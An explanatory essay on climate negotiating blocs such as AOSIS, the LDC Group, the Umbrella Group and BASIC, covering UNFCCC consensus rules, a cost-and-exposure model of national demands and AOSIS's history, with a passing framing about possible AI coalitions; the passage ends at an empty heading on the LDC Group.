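# Climate negotiating blocs and shared costs: AOSIS, the least developed countries, the Umbrella Group, BASIC, and what they suggest about coalitions on AI

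## What are the climate negotiating blocs, and why do countries bargain through them?

Climate negotiating blocs are groups of countries that openly coordinate and defend a common position in the United Nations climate talks. Almost every government belongs to at least one, and many belong to several. The official list, UNFCCC's *Party Groupings*, has 16 entries; the newest is a group of landlocked developing countries, which joined in June 2025. Four of the 16 cover most of the range from countries with the most to lose from warming to countries with the most emissions to cut. They are the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the group of countries the UN classes as least developed (the LDC Group), the Umbrella Group of mostly rich countries outside the European Union, and BASIC (Brazil, South Africa, India and China). Governments that tried to negotiate limits on advanced AI would also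 face a shared danger and unevenly spread costs, and the climate blocs offer more than thirty years of experience for comparison.

### The convention and its two kinds of country

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and the secretariat that runs them is also called the UNFCCC. Governments signed the convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. Its 198 members, called parties, meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The first met in Berlin in 1995 and the thirty-first in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Two later treaties build on the convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country write its own pledge.

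Annex I of the convention lists the countries that were industrialised in 1992, which included the rich democracies as well as Russia and other economies emerging from communism. All other countries are called "non-Annex I" countries. Only Annex I countries received binding targets at Kyoto. The division rests on a principle in Article 3 of the convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that all countries share the duty to protect the climate but richer ones should move first and do more.

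Governments have argued about that principle ever since, and much of the argument is about which emissions to count. Dialogue Earth's *The negotiating blocs that will steer COP26*, a guide to the 2021 talks, describes two positions. The Umbrella Group wants responsibility to follow current emissions and the same reporting rules to apply to all countries. China and India answer that the developed countries used up most of the room in the atmosphere for emissions before anyone else industrialised. The United States alone accounts for about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1750, and the EU countries account for another 22%.

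Both sides can cite real emissions data. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Union's emissions database, shows that China emitted less than half as much fossil carbon dioxide as the United States in 1990, but 2.8 times as much in 2024. Saudi Arabia, which is outside Annex I, now emits more than Germany, which is in it. Yet governments have hardly revised the Annex I list, and the secretariat still uses it. UNFCCC (2026) counted 41 Annex I parties that recalculated their 1990 emissions in this year's reports.

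### Why one objection can stop a decision

COPs decide by consensus, so in practice a decision passes only if no country formally objects. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this unplanned system to a dispute that governments failed to settle before the first COP and have not settled since.

Under most UN environmental treaties, members seek consensus and vote if that fails. The climate secretariat drafted similar rules for Berlin, with a two-thirds majority vote as the last resort in draft rule 42. But the convention required governments to adopt the rules by consensus, and members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, refused any fallback vote on matters of substance. They had a clear motive, because AOSIS and Germany had already proposed drafts of a stronger treaty with binding targets for rich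 countries, and a consensus requirement would let the oil exporters block it. Lobbyists with ties to American fossil-fuel and car companies openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates during plenary meetings.

Oil exporters and donor countries both stood in the way of agreement. The donors, above all the United States and France, insisted on consensus for decisions about money, while developing countries wanted votes. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those about money. Developing countries liked the idea, but donors could not accept it because they would have lost every such vote. The conference did not agree on any rules, so it applied the draft ones without rule 42, the voting rule, as UNFCCC recorded in a paper for the second COP. Every COP since has done the same.

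One of the few exceptions is that three quarters of the parties can amend the convention. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to use this rule to introduce voting, but their proposal never gathered enough support, and nobody has discussed it since 2018.

The Energy Mix, a climate news site, describes the result as a de facto veto for every country. That is roughly right, but the conference president decides what counts as an objection, and presidents have decided differently. Depledge's examples follow no simple head count:

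- In 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún COP overruled Bolivia, which stood alone, with the remark that "consensus does not mean unanimity".
- In 2012 the Qatari president at Doha gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol while Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine, was asking for the floor.
- In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and their refusal blocked the text.
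- In 2021 objections, principally from China, India and South Africa, turned a coal "phaseout" into a "phase down" in the last minutes of the Glasgow summit.

A lone delegation therefore can't be sure its veto will work. A conference president will probably think harder before gavelling through a decision over the objections of several dozen countries, or of the largest emitters acting together, which is one good reason to belong to a bloc.

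Under rule 16 of the same draft rules, an unfinished item moves automatically to the next session's agenda. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how negotiators in 2026 postponed a text on adaptation until the Antalya talks under this rule. An objector therefore loses little by delaying, and delay suits some countries much better than others. Still, Grist notes that decisions that take every country's view into account are more legitimate and more likely to be followed, though it credits these benefits to the search for consensus and not to the ban on voting. A delegate from Bangladesh, a country with a great deal to lose, complained in 2022 that consensus produced "lowest common denominator" outcomes.

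### What members gain from a bloc, and what they give up

Membership in a negotiating bloc is separate from membership in a treaty. The United States has left the Paris Agreement (Xinhua, *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足*, 2026), but the UNFCCC still lists it in the Umbrella Group. Blocs also differ from the UN's five regional groups, which exist mainly to fill committee seats. Australia and Japan, for example, are in different regional groups but the same climate bloc.

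For small countries, the most obvious benefit of a bloc is being heard. Carbon Brief's *The UNFCCC negotiating alliances*, a guide to the groups at the 2015 Paris talks, describes weaker countries banding together so that the United States, Russia and China cannot ignore them. Tufts Magazine makes the same point about trade, where Mexico may prefer multilateral negotiations, in which it can find partners, to facing the United States alone.

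Blocs also give small delegations access to more expertise. A COP runs many meetings at once, on subjects from carbon accounting to insurance, and a delegation of four or five people cannot attend them all. Members of a bloc can divide the meetings among themselves and share what they learn. Large countries benefit too, because 198 parties cannot all speak on every paragraph, and a few group coordinators can agree on a text far faster.

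The drawback is that members must compromise with one another before they bargain with other countries. This can be hard in the Group of 77 and China (G77), the broad bloc of developing countries. It dates from 1964 and has about 135 members, including both Saudi Arabia, which depends on oil exports, and the Maldives, which rising seas may flood. Such a group can agree that rich countries should pay more, but it has much more trouble agreeing on how fast the world should stop burning oil. Smaller blocs inside the G77 speak for themselves. Even BASIC, with only four members, can struggle to agree. Dialogue Earth recounts that Brazil once proposed a scheme of concentric circles, with strict targets for developed countries at the centre and looser ones for developing countries further out, but could not persuade China or India, its partners in the bloc.

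A bloc's unity also varies by subject. Carbon Brief reported that observers saw the G77 as increasingly divided until shortly before the Paris summit, when a push to have more countries pay climate finance reunited its members.

Climate blocs differ in what holds them together. *Coalition strategies in the climate negotiations* (Bhandary, 2017) sorts them into three types, using a typology that the negotiation scholar Christophe Dupont proposed in 1996. Political coalitions include the G77 and ALBA, a left-wing Latin American alliance; judging by these examples, their members share an outlook on world affairs that reaches well beyond climate. AOSIS and the LDC Group are issue-specific coalitions, whose members share a particular stake in the outcome. Bhandary classes the Umbrella Group and BASIC as structural or tactical coalitions, whose members work together because their positions in the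 talks happen to align.

These labels fit some blocs imperfectly. Poverty defines the LDC Group, but it is not a climate issue in the way that sea level is. Calling a bloc tactical also doesn't explain why its members' positions align. One possible reason is that cutting emissions would cost them all a lot.

### Abatement cost and climate exposure

Abatement cost is what a country gives up to cut its emissions, usually stated as a share of its national income. A programme that costs $10 billion a year takes 1% of a $1 trillion economy and 10% of a $100 billion one. Households would face similar differences if a town asked each of them to halve the fuel it burns for heating. A family in a modern, well-insulated flat could just turn down a dial, while a family on the same income in a draughty farmhouse with an old oil boiler might have to spend several months' pay. The farmhouse's *marginal*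 abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne, also rises as the family cuts further, because the first savings need only a cheap roll of draught strip and the last ones require a new heating system.

Climate exposure, which some authors call ecological vulnerability, is the harm a country expects from warming, relative to its size and means to cope. Two families might live beside a river that floods more often each decade. One owns a bungalow on the bank and has no insurance or savings. The other rents on the third floor and could move next month. The same water reaches both buildings, but only the family in the bungalow stands to lose nearly everything it has.

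A country can be high on both quantities, low on both, or high on only one, and political scientists have used the combination to predict what each government will demand.

### The four blocs today

Membership of the blocs changes, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with climate. The LDC Group follows a UN list based on income and other development measures. The list has had 43 countries since Laos left it on 24 November 2026, according to the World Trade Organization (2026). Bangladesh was due to leave the same day, but the UN General Assembly gave it until November 2029 and gave Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Both countries had asked for more time, and both would lose duty-free access to European markets when they left the list. Seven countries, including Haiti and Tuvalu, belong to both AOSIS and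 the LDC Group.

The emission shares in the table are sums of EDGAR's figures for each country's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, the latest year with a full country list. A few members account for much of most blocs' totals. The United States emits 63% of the Umbrella Group's total, and the other ten members together emit about 7% of the world total. Bangladesh emits nearly a third of the LDC Group's total, and Singapore, a rich port city, emits nearly a third of AOSIS's.

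Fossil carbon dioxide makes up about three quarters of all greenhouse gas emissions, and counting it alone understates the share of poor farming countries, which emit much of their total as methane from livestock and rice fields. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, citing the UN Environment Programme, puts the least developed countries at 3% of all greenhouse gas emissions. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) gives newer all-gas figures for the largest emitters, with China at 29.5% of the 2025 total, the United States at 11.1%, India at 8.3% and Japan at 2%. The blocs' shares are of the same order of magnitude on either measure. An agreement without BASIC would leave out more than a third of emissions, while AOSIS could cut its emissions to zero with almost no effect on the climate. A bloc's share indicates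 how much the others need its cooperation, but it is a poor guide to what cutting emissions would cost its members or how warming would affect them.

| Bloc | Formed | Members, December 2026 | Also in the G77 and China | Share of world fossil CO2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | 1990 | 39 small island and low-lying coastal states | Most | About 0.5% |
| LDC Group | About 2000 | 43 countries on the UN list | Nearly all | About 1.1% |
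| Umbrella Group | After the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 | 11: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States | None | 18.6% |
| BASIC | 2009 | 4: Brazil, South Africa, India, China | All | 43.4% |

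## How do costs and exposure predict what a country will demand?

A government that expects severe harm from pollution and can cut it cheaply will probably ask for a strict treaty, while one that expects little harm and would have to pay a lot will probably resist. Political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta built a theory on this reasoning in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). They assumed that governments follow their countries' own interests, and that a country's abatement cost and ecological vulnerability, which for greenhouse gases means climate exposure, are enough for a first guess at its government's position.

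### Four kinds of country

The theory scores each country as high or low on both quantities, which gives four types.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest. Intermediates want protection but find it expensive, while bystanders could cut emissions cheaply but have little reason to. The theory places both between pushers and draggers, without ranking one above the other.

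"High" and "low" are relative to the other countries that face the same problem. In a later encyclopedia article, *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) concede that this makes the scheme fragile when countries barely differ, because each country's category then depends on the choice of dividing line. They also argue that the scheme separates countries that a simple split between rich and poor would group together. Western countries pressed hardest for limits on greenhouse gases in the 1990s, but the United States tended to be a dragger. Most developing countries doubted the need to act, but the small island states did not.

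### Tests on ozone and acid rain

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on two air pollution treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that thin the ozone layer. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its European members to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Sulphur dioxide causes acid rain, which damages lakes and forests.

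They measured abatement cost as a share of national income, using estimates from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis for sulphur. Exposure was harder to measure. For acid rain, they measured how far pollution exceeded critical loads, the amounts of acid that an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates, since a thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light. This measure was rough because skin cancer has other causes, the sample was too small to separate them statistically, and Austria and the Netherlands had no figures for the mid-1970s.

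The predictions for ozone largely held, with two exceptions. West Germany scored as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Changing costs may partly explain these exceptions. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that governments accepted stricter ozone rules as abatement became cheaper, and that countries with clean technology to sell favoured stricter rules. West Germany announced a phase-out of CFCs by 1995 after its government concluded that substitutes were nearly ready for almost every use. If scores can change during a negotiation, a prediction made at the start may be wrong by the end.

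The theory explained only the pushers' behaviour on acid rain well. Most countries of the other three types did little about sulphur in the 1980s and early 1990s. Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, looked at costs and exposure separately, comparing 15 European countries that had ratified the Helsinki Protocol with nine that had not. The estimated cost of compliance averaged 0.20% of national income a year for the ratifiers and 1.05% for the non-ratifiers. Romania and Yugoslavia, with by far the highest costs, raise the non-ratifiers' average, but the ratio between the medians, 0.04% and 0.60%, is even larger.

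Exposure mattered less. Acid deposition exceeded critical loads by somewhat more in the countries that ratified, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure may be flawed, since Sweden and Norway were among the first to demand sulphur cuts, yet both score below the average for the 24 countries. Sprinz suspected that his coarse coding of the data had hidden a stronger effect. Ratifiers differed more clearly in the share of their sulphur that came from abroad, which was 69%, against 47% for the others. A country whose pollution comes from its neighbours has an obvious reason to want a treaty.

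Some scholars would drop exposure and use cost alone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that a country with no exposure would have no reason to accept costly cuts. Their reply seems logically right, though the sulphur data give some support to using cost alone.

Low costs didn't guarantee support. Britain could have complied for 0.04% of national income, a slightly smaller share than West Germany, and its environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain's low exposure makes it a bystander in the theory. The theory predicts that bystanders will give lukewarm support, but not whether they will sign.

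According to Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course*, West Germany was one of the most forceful opponents of sulphur cuts to reduce acid rain until 1982, and then joined the Nordic countries in demanding them. Its costs had been fairly low all along, so the main change was in how much damage it believed it was suffering. *Der Spiegel* magazine ran a three-part series on dying forests in November 1981, an official report in autumn 1982 classed 7.7% of the forest area as damaged, and the Green Party began to do well in elections. Researchers later concluded that air pollution was only one of many causes of the damage. Governments act on the exposure they perceive, which can change within a year or two.

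The theory was less accurate when it was first applied to climate policy. Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, predicted the positions of 24 industrialised countries and got 11 right. His scheme allowed three possible responses, so random guessing would have got about eight right.

### A model of a joint cut

The theory ranks countries' demands but doesn't predict how far apart they will be, which a small model can show. Suppose N countries of equal size are negotiating a single percentage, x, by which each will cut its emissions. Gains and costs are in billions of dollars a year, and avoided harm counts at its money value.

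Let b be what a country gains from each 1% cut by any one of the N countries, itself included. A highly exposed country has a high b. If all N countries cut by x%, the country gains N·b·x.

The country's own cut costs it (c/2)·x². Because x is squared, doubling the cut quadruples the cost. One more percentage point costs about c·x, so c sets how steeply the marginal abatement cost rises. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies a treaty model to space debris, has the same cost term. The country's net gain from the deal is:

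N·b·x − (c/2)·x²

Each further percentage point brings the country another N·b in benefits and costs it about c·x. The country wants the cut to grow until the two are equal, so its preferred cut is x = N·b/c. A larger cut gives it a smaller net gain, but is still better than no deal until that gain falls to zero, when N·b·x = (c/2)·x², or x = 2N·b/c. The largest cut a country would accept is therefore twice the one it prefers.

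A country acting alone would receive only b·x from its own cut, and would stop at b/c. With four countries, that is a quarter of the cut it would want in a joint deal. The reason, as *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* (2007) explains, is that a country that cuts alone pays the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

Take four countries, one of each type. Let b be 4 for high exposure and 0.5 for low, and let c be 4 for high costs and 0.4 for low.

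| Country | b | c | Preferred cut | Largest acceptable cut | Net gain from a 1% cut | Net gain from a 4% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 4 | 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 15.8 | 60.8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 4 | 4% | 8% | 14 | 32 |
| Bystander | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Dragger | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5% | 1% | 0 | −24 |

The bystander wants a slightly larger cut than the intermediate only because, in the numbers chosen here, high costs are ten times low costs while high exposure is eight times low exposure. If exposure varied more than costs, the intermediate would want the larger cut.

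Under the consensus rule, nothing above 1% can pass because the dragger would object, even though the other three countries would all accept 8% and the pusher would like five times that. That 1% limit is the "lowest common denominator" that the delegate from Bangladesh complained about. The pusher also has a veto, but it is of little use, because blocking a 1% deal for being too weak would lose the pusher a gain of 15.8.

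### Paying the least willing country

A 4% cut is close to the best uniform cut for the four countries combined. Their total gain would be 73.6, compared with 31.6 at 1%. The dragger would lose 24 and the pusher would gain 60.8, so if the pusher paid the dragger between 24 and 60.8, both would be better off than with no deal.

Economists call it a side payment when one country pays another to cooperate. Finland, for example, has been willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because that pollution harms Finland. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that such transfers are most effective when they are small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's.

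The dragger can demand a larger payment if it expects the others to go ahead without it. If the other three cut by 4% anyway, the dragger would gain 6 without making any cuts itself, so it would want at least 30 to join. The pusher would then gain only 16 from the dragger's participation and would refuse to pay the whole sum. All three together would gain 34, enough to cover the payment, but they would have to agree on how to split it. The treaty model in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* also requires that payments leave every member better off inside the agreement than outside it.

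A more basic problem arises when the most exposed countries are poor. Most of the pusher's 60.8 is avoided harm, such as homes that don't flood and harvests that don't fail. A poor government can't spend avoided harm and would struggle to borrow against it. If the pusher could raise only 5, the dragger would accept a cut of about 2.2%. If the intermediate were poor as well, the only other possible donor would be the bystander, which would gain just 4.8 from a 4% cut and so would never pay 24 for it.

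Most members of AOSIS and the LDC Group are highly exposed to climate change, and few could afford to pay the United States or China to cut emissions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) formally models treaties between vulnerable and invulnerable countries. It offers an interpretation in which the vulnerable countries are instead rich ones whose citizens care about the environment, and the invulnerable ones are poorer countries with more urgent problems. Side payments could work well there, because the countries that want the cuts also have the money.

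Paying a country doesn't guarantee that it will cut emissions, either. In extending their theory to compliance, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect draggers that sign a treaty to comply little or not at all. Some would sign mainly to get resources from other countries or to influence the next round of talks. A sensible donor would pay in instalments, after checking that the cuts had been made.

### What the model leaves out

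In the model, every country must make the same cut, which is wasteful when costs differ. The four countries' combined gain would be largest, about 223, if the pusher and the bystander each cut by 22.5% and the other two by 2.25%. The dragger would then gain without any payment, but the bystander would lose 76.5, and the others would have to compensate it instead. Setting different targets can make a deal much better, but it also changes which countries have a reason to object.

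The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie, 2013) describes an alternative from the political scientist Robert Putnam, the "two-level game", in which a government bargains with groups at home and with other governments at the same time. A treaty that benefits a country as a whole may still ruin its coal companies, which may have more influence over ministers than the people the treaty would protect. Individual leaders matter too, and not only in Britain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite an interview study by Yasuko Kawashima, who found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts in carbon dioxide regardless of the costs or the evidence of harm.

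The formula leaves out fairness and the dispute over past emissions. It predicts that two countries with the same b and c would make identical demands, but in reality the one that industrialised later may well reject a deal that would leave it better off.

Each country in the model cares only about its own gain, but governments also compare themselves with rivals. After West Germany tightened its rules on power stations, it pressed the European Community to adopt similar ones, partly so that its main trading partners would bear the same burden. Rivalry can also rule out side payments, since a government may refuse to send billions of dollars to a competitor even when it would gain more than it paid.

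The model fixes b and c, although both can change. Halving c doubles both the cut a country prefers and the largest cut it will accept. If new technology reduced the dragger's c from 4 to 0.4, the dragger would become a bystander, and the consensus limit would rise from 1% to the 8% that the intermediate can accept. A change in perceived exposure can have a similar effect. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggested that China would favour cuts more strongly if it came to see its low-lying coast as more at risk from rising seas.

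They defend leaving so much out by saying that the theory is meant to give only a first estimate, and that extra factors should be added only if they improve its predictions. That is a reasonable standard for a theory about demands, but using the theory to predict blocs also requires assuming that countries with similar demands will organise together.

### From similar demands to a bloc

Countries that want similar cuts give up little by adopting a common position, and they gain shared staff and more influence. A pusher and a dragger would have to settle on a figure between 40% and 0.5% that neither would be happy to defend. Other things being equal, blocs should form among countries of the same type.

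Countries with similar demands may still not form a bloc. They can want the same target for different reasons. The intermediate and the bystander want nearly the same number and could agree on 4% or 5%, but then quarrel about money, because the intermediate finds the cuts expensive and the bystander doesn't. Poor countries with the same exposure may compete for the same aid. Organising a bloc also takes work, and each member may hope that another will do it. Draggers need a bloc less than pushers do, since one objection usually stops a decision, though a conference president may overrule a lone objector.

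The acid rain talks produced a group of like-minded countries known as the "30% Club". Its original members, the Nordic countries, Switzerland, Austria, Canada, France and West Germany, signed a declaration in March 1984 promising to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Sprinz and Wahl report that many Eastern European governments declared a similar aim at a conference in Munich later that year, and that the enlarged coalition made the Helsinki Protocol possible. Sprinz estimated costs for eight of the club's original members, and none exceeded 0.12% of national income. Costs varied far more among the countries that stayed out of the protocol, from 0.04% in Britain to 4.36% in Yugoslavia.

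## How did the small island states and the least developed countries form their blocs?

Small island states organised to demand emissions cuts from other countries, because they emit too little greenhouse gas for their own example to matter. The countries in the 30% Club, by contrast, could set an example by cutting their own sulphur emissions. The least developed countries organised a decade after the island states, mainly to get help with damage they could not afford.

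### The founding of AOSIS

In November 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of small states on sea level rise in its capital, Malé. That meeting and the declaration it adopted helped create AOSIS, according to the Maldives Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Organisations*. The alliance was formed in Geneva in November 1990, according to the UIA yearbook entry *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*. The Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago led 24 founding states from every UN region (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012, *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*). Negotiations on the climate convention were about to begin, and few of these governments could hope to influence them alone.

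AOSIS members differ greatly. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and Haiti one of the poorest. Papua New Guinea has mountains and large rainforests, while Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives consist entirely of low coral atolls. Atoll states worry about ceasing to exist, as Betzold and colleagues point out, whereas Belize or Cuba would suffer serious coastal damage but may be able to adapt.

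Small island states all have a lot to lose for their size. More than 80% of the Maldives' land is less than a metre above sea level. On higher islands, a single storm can cost more than a year's national income. Dominica's government put the damage and losses from Hurricane Maria in 2017 at 226% of GDP, while Hurricane Katrina cost the United States about 1% of its GDP in 2005. These figures indicate how much an island has at stake if storms get stronger. They don't measure the harm from warming, because hurricanes struck the Caribbean long before people warmed the climate.

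The members also contribute very little to climate change. Together they account for less than 1% each of the world's land, population, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions.

AOSIS nevertheless gained a recognised place in the talks. The UN's five regional groups had previously shared all the seats on the Bureau, the committee of officers that helps run each COP, but small islands won a seat of their own and later gained seats on the boards of several climate funds. Betzold and colleagues cite an early study by W. J. Davis, who attributed the alliance's influence to the justice of its cause, scientific support, unity against a common threat and the skill of its first chair, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert Van Lierop. AOSIS also started early and prepared well, which it could do only by pooling staff. Its members sent an average of two delegates each to the first COP in 1995.

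### The 1994 draft protocol

The 1992 convention contained no binding emission targets. In September 1994 Annette des Iles, Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador to the UN, submitted a draft protocol on behalf of AOSIS that would have added them. The convention requires the secretariat to circulate any proposed protocol at least six months before the COP that will consider it. The secretariat sent this one out on 21 September, a week before the deadline for the Berlin COP.

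UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994) reproduces the full text of the draft. It would have required each Annex I country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, and to adopt targets for other greenhouse gases. The 20% figure came from the "Toronto target", which a 1988 conference in that city had made popular. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, noted at the time that the draft placed no additional obligations on developing countries.

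AOSIS was therefore demanding a deep cut that its own members would not have to make. Because it exempted them, the proposal is weak evidence of their abatement costs, which makes it hard to tell whether they were pushers or intermediates in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme. Trinidad and Tobago submitted the draft even though it produces oil and gas and the cuts would have shrunk its market.

Some of the procedural clauses were as ambitious as the target. Parties could have amended the protocol by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus, a fallback of the kind Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were blocking in the convention's own rules. The protocol would have entered into force once any 30 countries had ratified it. AOSIS has more members than that today, so in principle small islands could have brought such a treaty into force by themselves, though it would not have bound any country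 with significant emissions. The Kyoto Protocol was later made much harder to bring into force. It needed 55 ratifications, and the Annex I countries among them had to account for at least 55% of the relevant carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–25 November 2000* (2000).

### What AOSIS got at Berlin

At first only some developing countries supported the AOSIS draft. China and the OPEC countries called negotiations premature. Most rich countries wanted a protocol that covered all greenhouse gases, but the United States avoided the word "protocol" and spoke of "new aims" instead. The United States and Australia could not accept the draft as a basis for negotiation because of its targets, timetables and focus on carbon dioxide.

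India changed the balance at Berlin by writing a draft decision to start negotiations on a protocol, which it had previously opposed. When the G77 could not agree to endorse the draft, India gathered 72 like-minded countries, known as the "Green Group", and worked on the text with environmental organisations. A theory based on costs and exposure does not easily explain India's switch, because neither can have changed much in the few weeks since the previous session. India may have switched because the text required nothing of it. Developing countries fought hard to keep commitments for themselves out of the text after Germany suggested different commitments for different categories of developing country.

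The conference president, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, shuttled between delegations through the last night to find a compromise. The result was the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996), it included the AOSIS proposal among the matters for negotiation, set a 1997 deadline and ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

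AOSIS accepted the decision but complained about it. None of its delegates had been in the room for the final phase, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they thought the text was weak and paid only lip service to their draft. Some blamed a few "obstinate and obstructionist countries". Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela, which were on the opposing side, entered formal reservations.

The negotiations that began in Berlin led to the Kyoto Protocol, under which Annex I countries promised to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. That was about a quarter of the cut AOSIS had proposed, with a later deadline. The AOSIS draft helped put binding targets on the agenda, but the countries that would have to pay for the cuts decided their size.

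### From a 20% cut to a 1.5°C limit

AOSIS's best-known demand, that warming be limited to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, came later. By the 2000s many governments treated 2°C as the threshold of dangerous climate change. In 2008 AOSIS commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany to study the effects of 2°C of warming, so that it could decide whether to ask for a stricter limit. Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target* quotes a former negotiator for Tuvalu, who concluded from the study that warming above 2°C "would be disastrous for Tuvalu".

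AOSIS drafted another treaty for the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It aimed to keep warming "well below" 1.5°C, with global emissions peaking by 2015 and falling at least 85% below 1990 levels by 2050. Tuvalu argued publicly for the 1.5°C limit at the summit, which settled on 2°C and a promise to consider 1.5°C. Governments agreed a year later to review the limit, and in 2015 a UN report based on the views of 70 scientists judged 2°C inadequate as a safe limit. By the Paris summit that December, 106 countries supported 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to pursue efforts to stay within that limit. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2019) describes this commitment as the result of a long struggle led by AOSIS.

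One reason for the success may be that a temperature limit doesn't assign costs. The 1994 draft specified what each Annex I country would have to cut and by when, but a country can endorse 1.5°C without accepting any particular cut. Emissions did not peak in 2015, and Argus Media reported a new record for 2025.

### Did AOSIS stay united?

Betzold and colleagues studied whether the alliance held together as the talks grew more complicated. They thought a longer agenda might either expose differences between members or help them compromise, by letting a member that gave way on one issue ask for support on another.

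The study divided the talks from 1995 to 2011 into three periods. Its main data were 176 written submissions to the secretariat from AOSIS or its members. The researchers counted the words related to each topic in these submissions. They also interviewed delegates and coded the delegation lists from 16 meetings and the statements that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded between December 2007 and December 2009.

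In the written submissions, the share of references made by AOSIS as a group fell sharply.

| Period | Group's share of references to adaptation | Group's share of references to mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 89% | 71% |
| 2001–2005 | 64% | 72% |
| 2006–2011 | 43% | 19% |

Only four AOSIS members submitted their own views on mitigation in the second period, but 23 did in the third. Most of these submissions repeated the group's demand that developed countries cut their emissions by at least 40% by 2020, so the increase was not a sign that the bloc was splitting. The Maldives went slightly further and asked for 45%. Sometimes a member proposed an idea that the group later adopted, as when Tuvalu suggested extending a levy on one type of carbon credit to other types to pay for adaptation.

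AOSIS members disagreed about forests. From 2005 governments discussed rewarding developing countries for slowing deforestation, and one option was to let them sell carbon credits to countries with emission targets. Papua New Guinea, which had introduced the topic with Costa Rica, favoured using the market, as did Guyana and Suriname, which are also heavily forested. Tuvalu, which has no comparable forests, opposed including forests in the carbon market. AOSIS never made a group submission on the subject. In the open sessions between 2007 and 2009 it made one group statement about deforestation, while Papua New Guinea made 18 statements, Tuvalu 16 and Guyana 15.

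Emissions from shipping and aviation caused a smaller dispute. Singapore, which has one of the world's largest harbours, wanted the UN's specialised shipping and aviation agencies to take the lead in regulating them. Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the climate convention to guide the rules.

These disputes fit the cost side of the theory fairly well. The members agreed on how much others should cut emissions, which would cost most of them little, and disagreed when a rule would earn or cost some of them money. Singapore is an exception, since it also sided with the supporters of forest credits despite having hardly any forest.

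The counts need some caution, partly because the study counted a joint submission once for each AOSIS member that signed it, which makes activity outside the group look larger. The topics partly reflect the secretariat's requests, since governments usually send submissions when it asks for them, often on technical or deadlocked subjects. Individual negotiators also affect the counts. Tuvalu intervened frequently in large part because of its chief negotiator, Ian Fry, an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist. The members also had far more people available to write and speak by 2009, when they sent 638 delegates to Copenhagen, compared with 67 at the first COP.

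Betzold and colleagues conclude that AOSIS remained cohesive despite these tensions, and their evidence supports this conclusion for the group's central demands. The delegates they interviewed mostly agreed, and one said, "We can't fight amongst ourselves, because we are not the enemy." A Samoan delegate thought Samoa could best help Tuvalu by giving it space, because people would listen more to a country in greater danger.

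### When the LDC Group began

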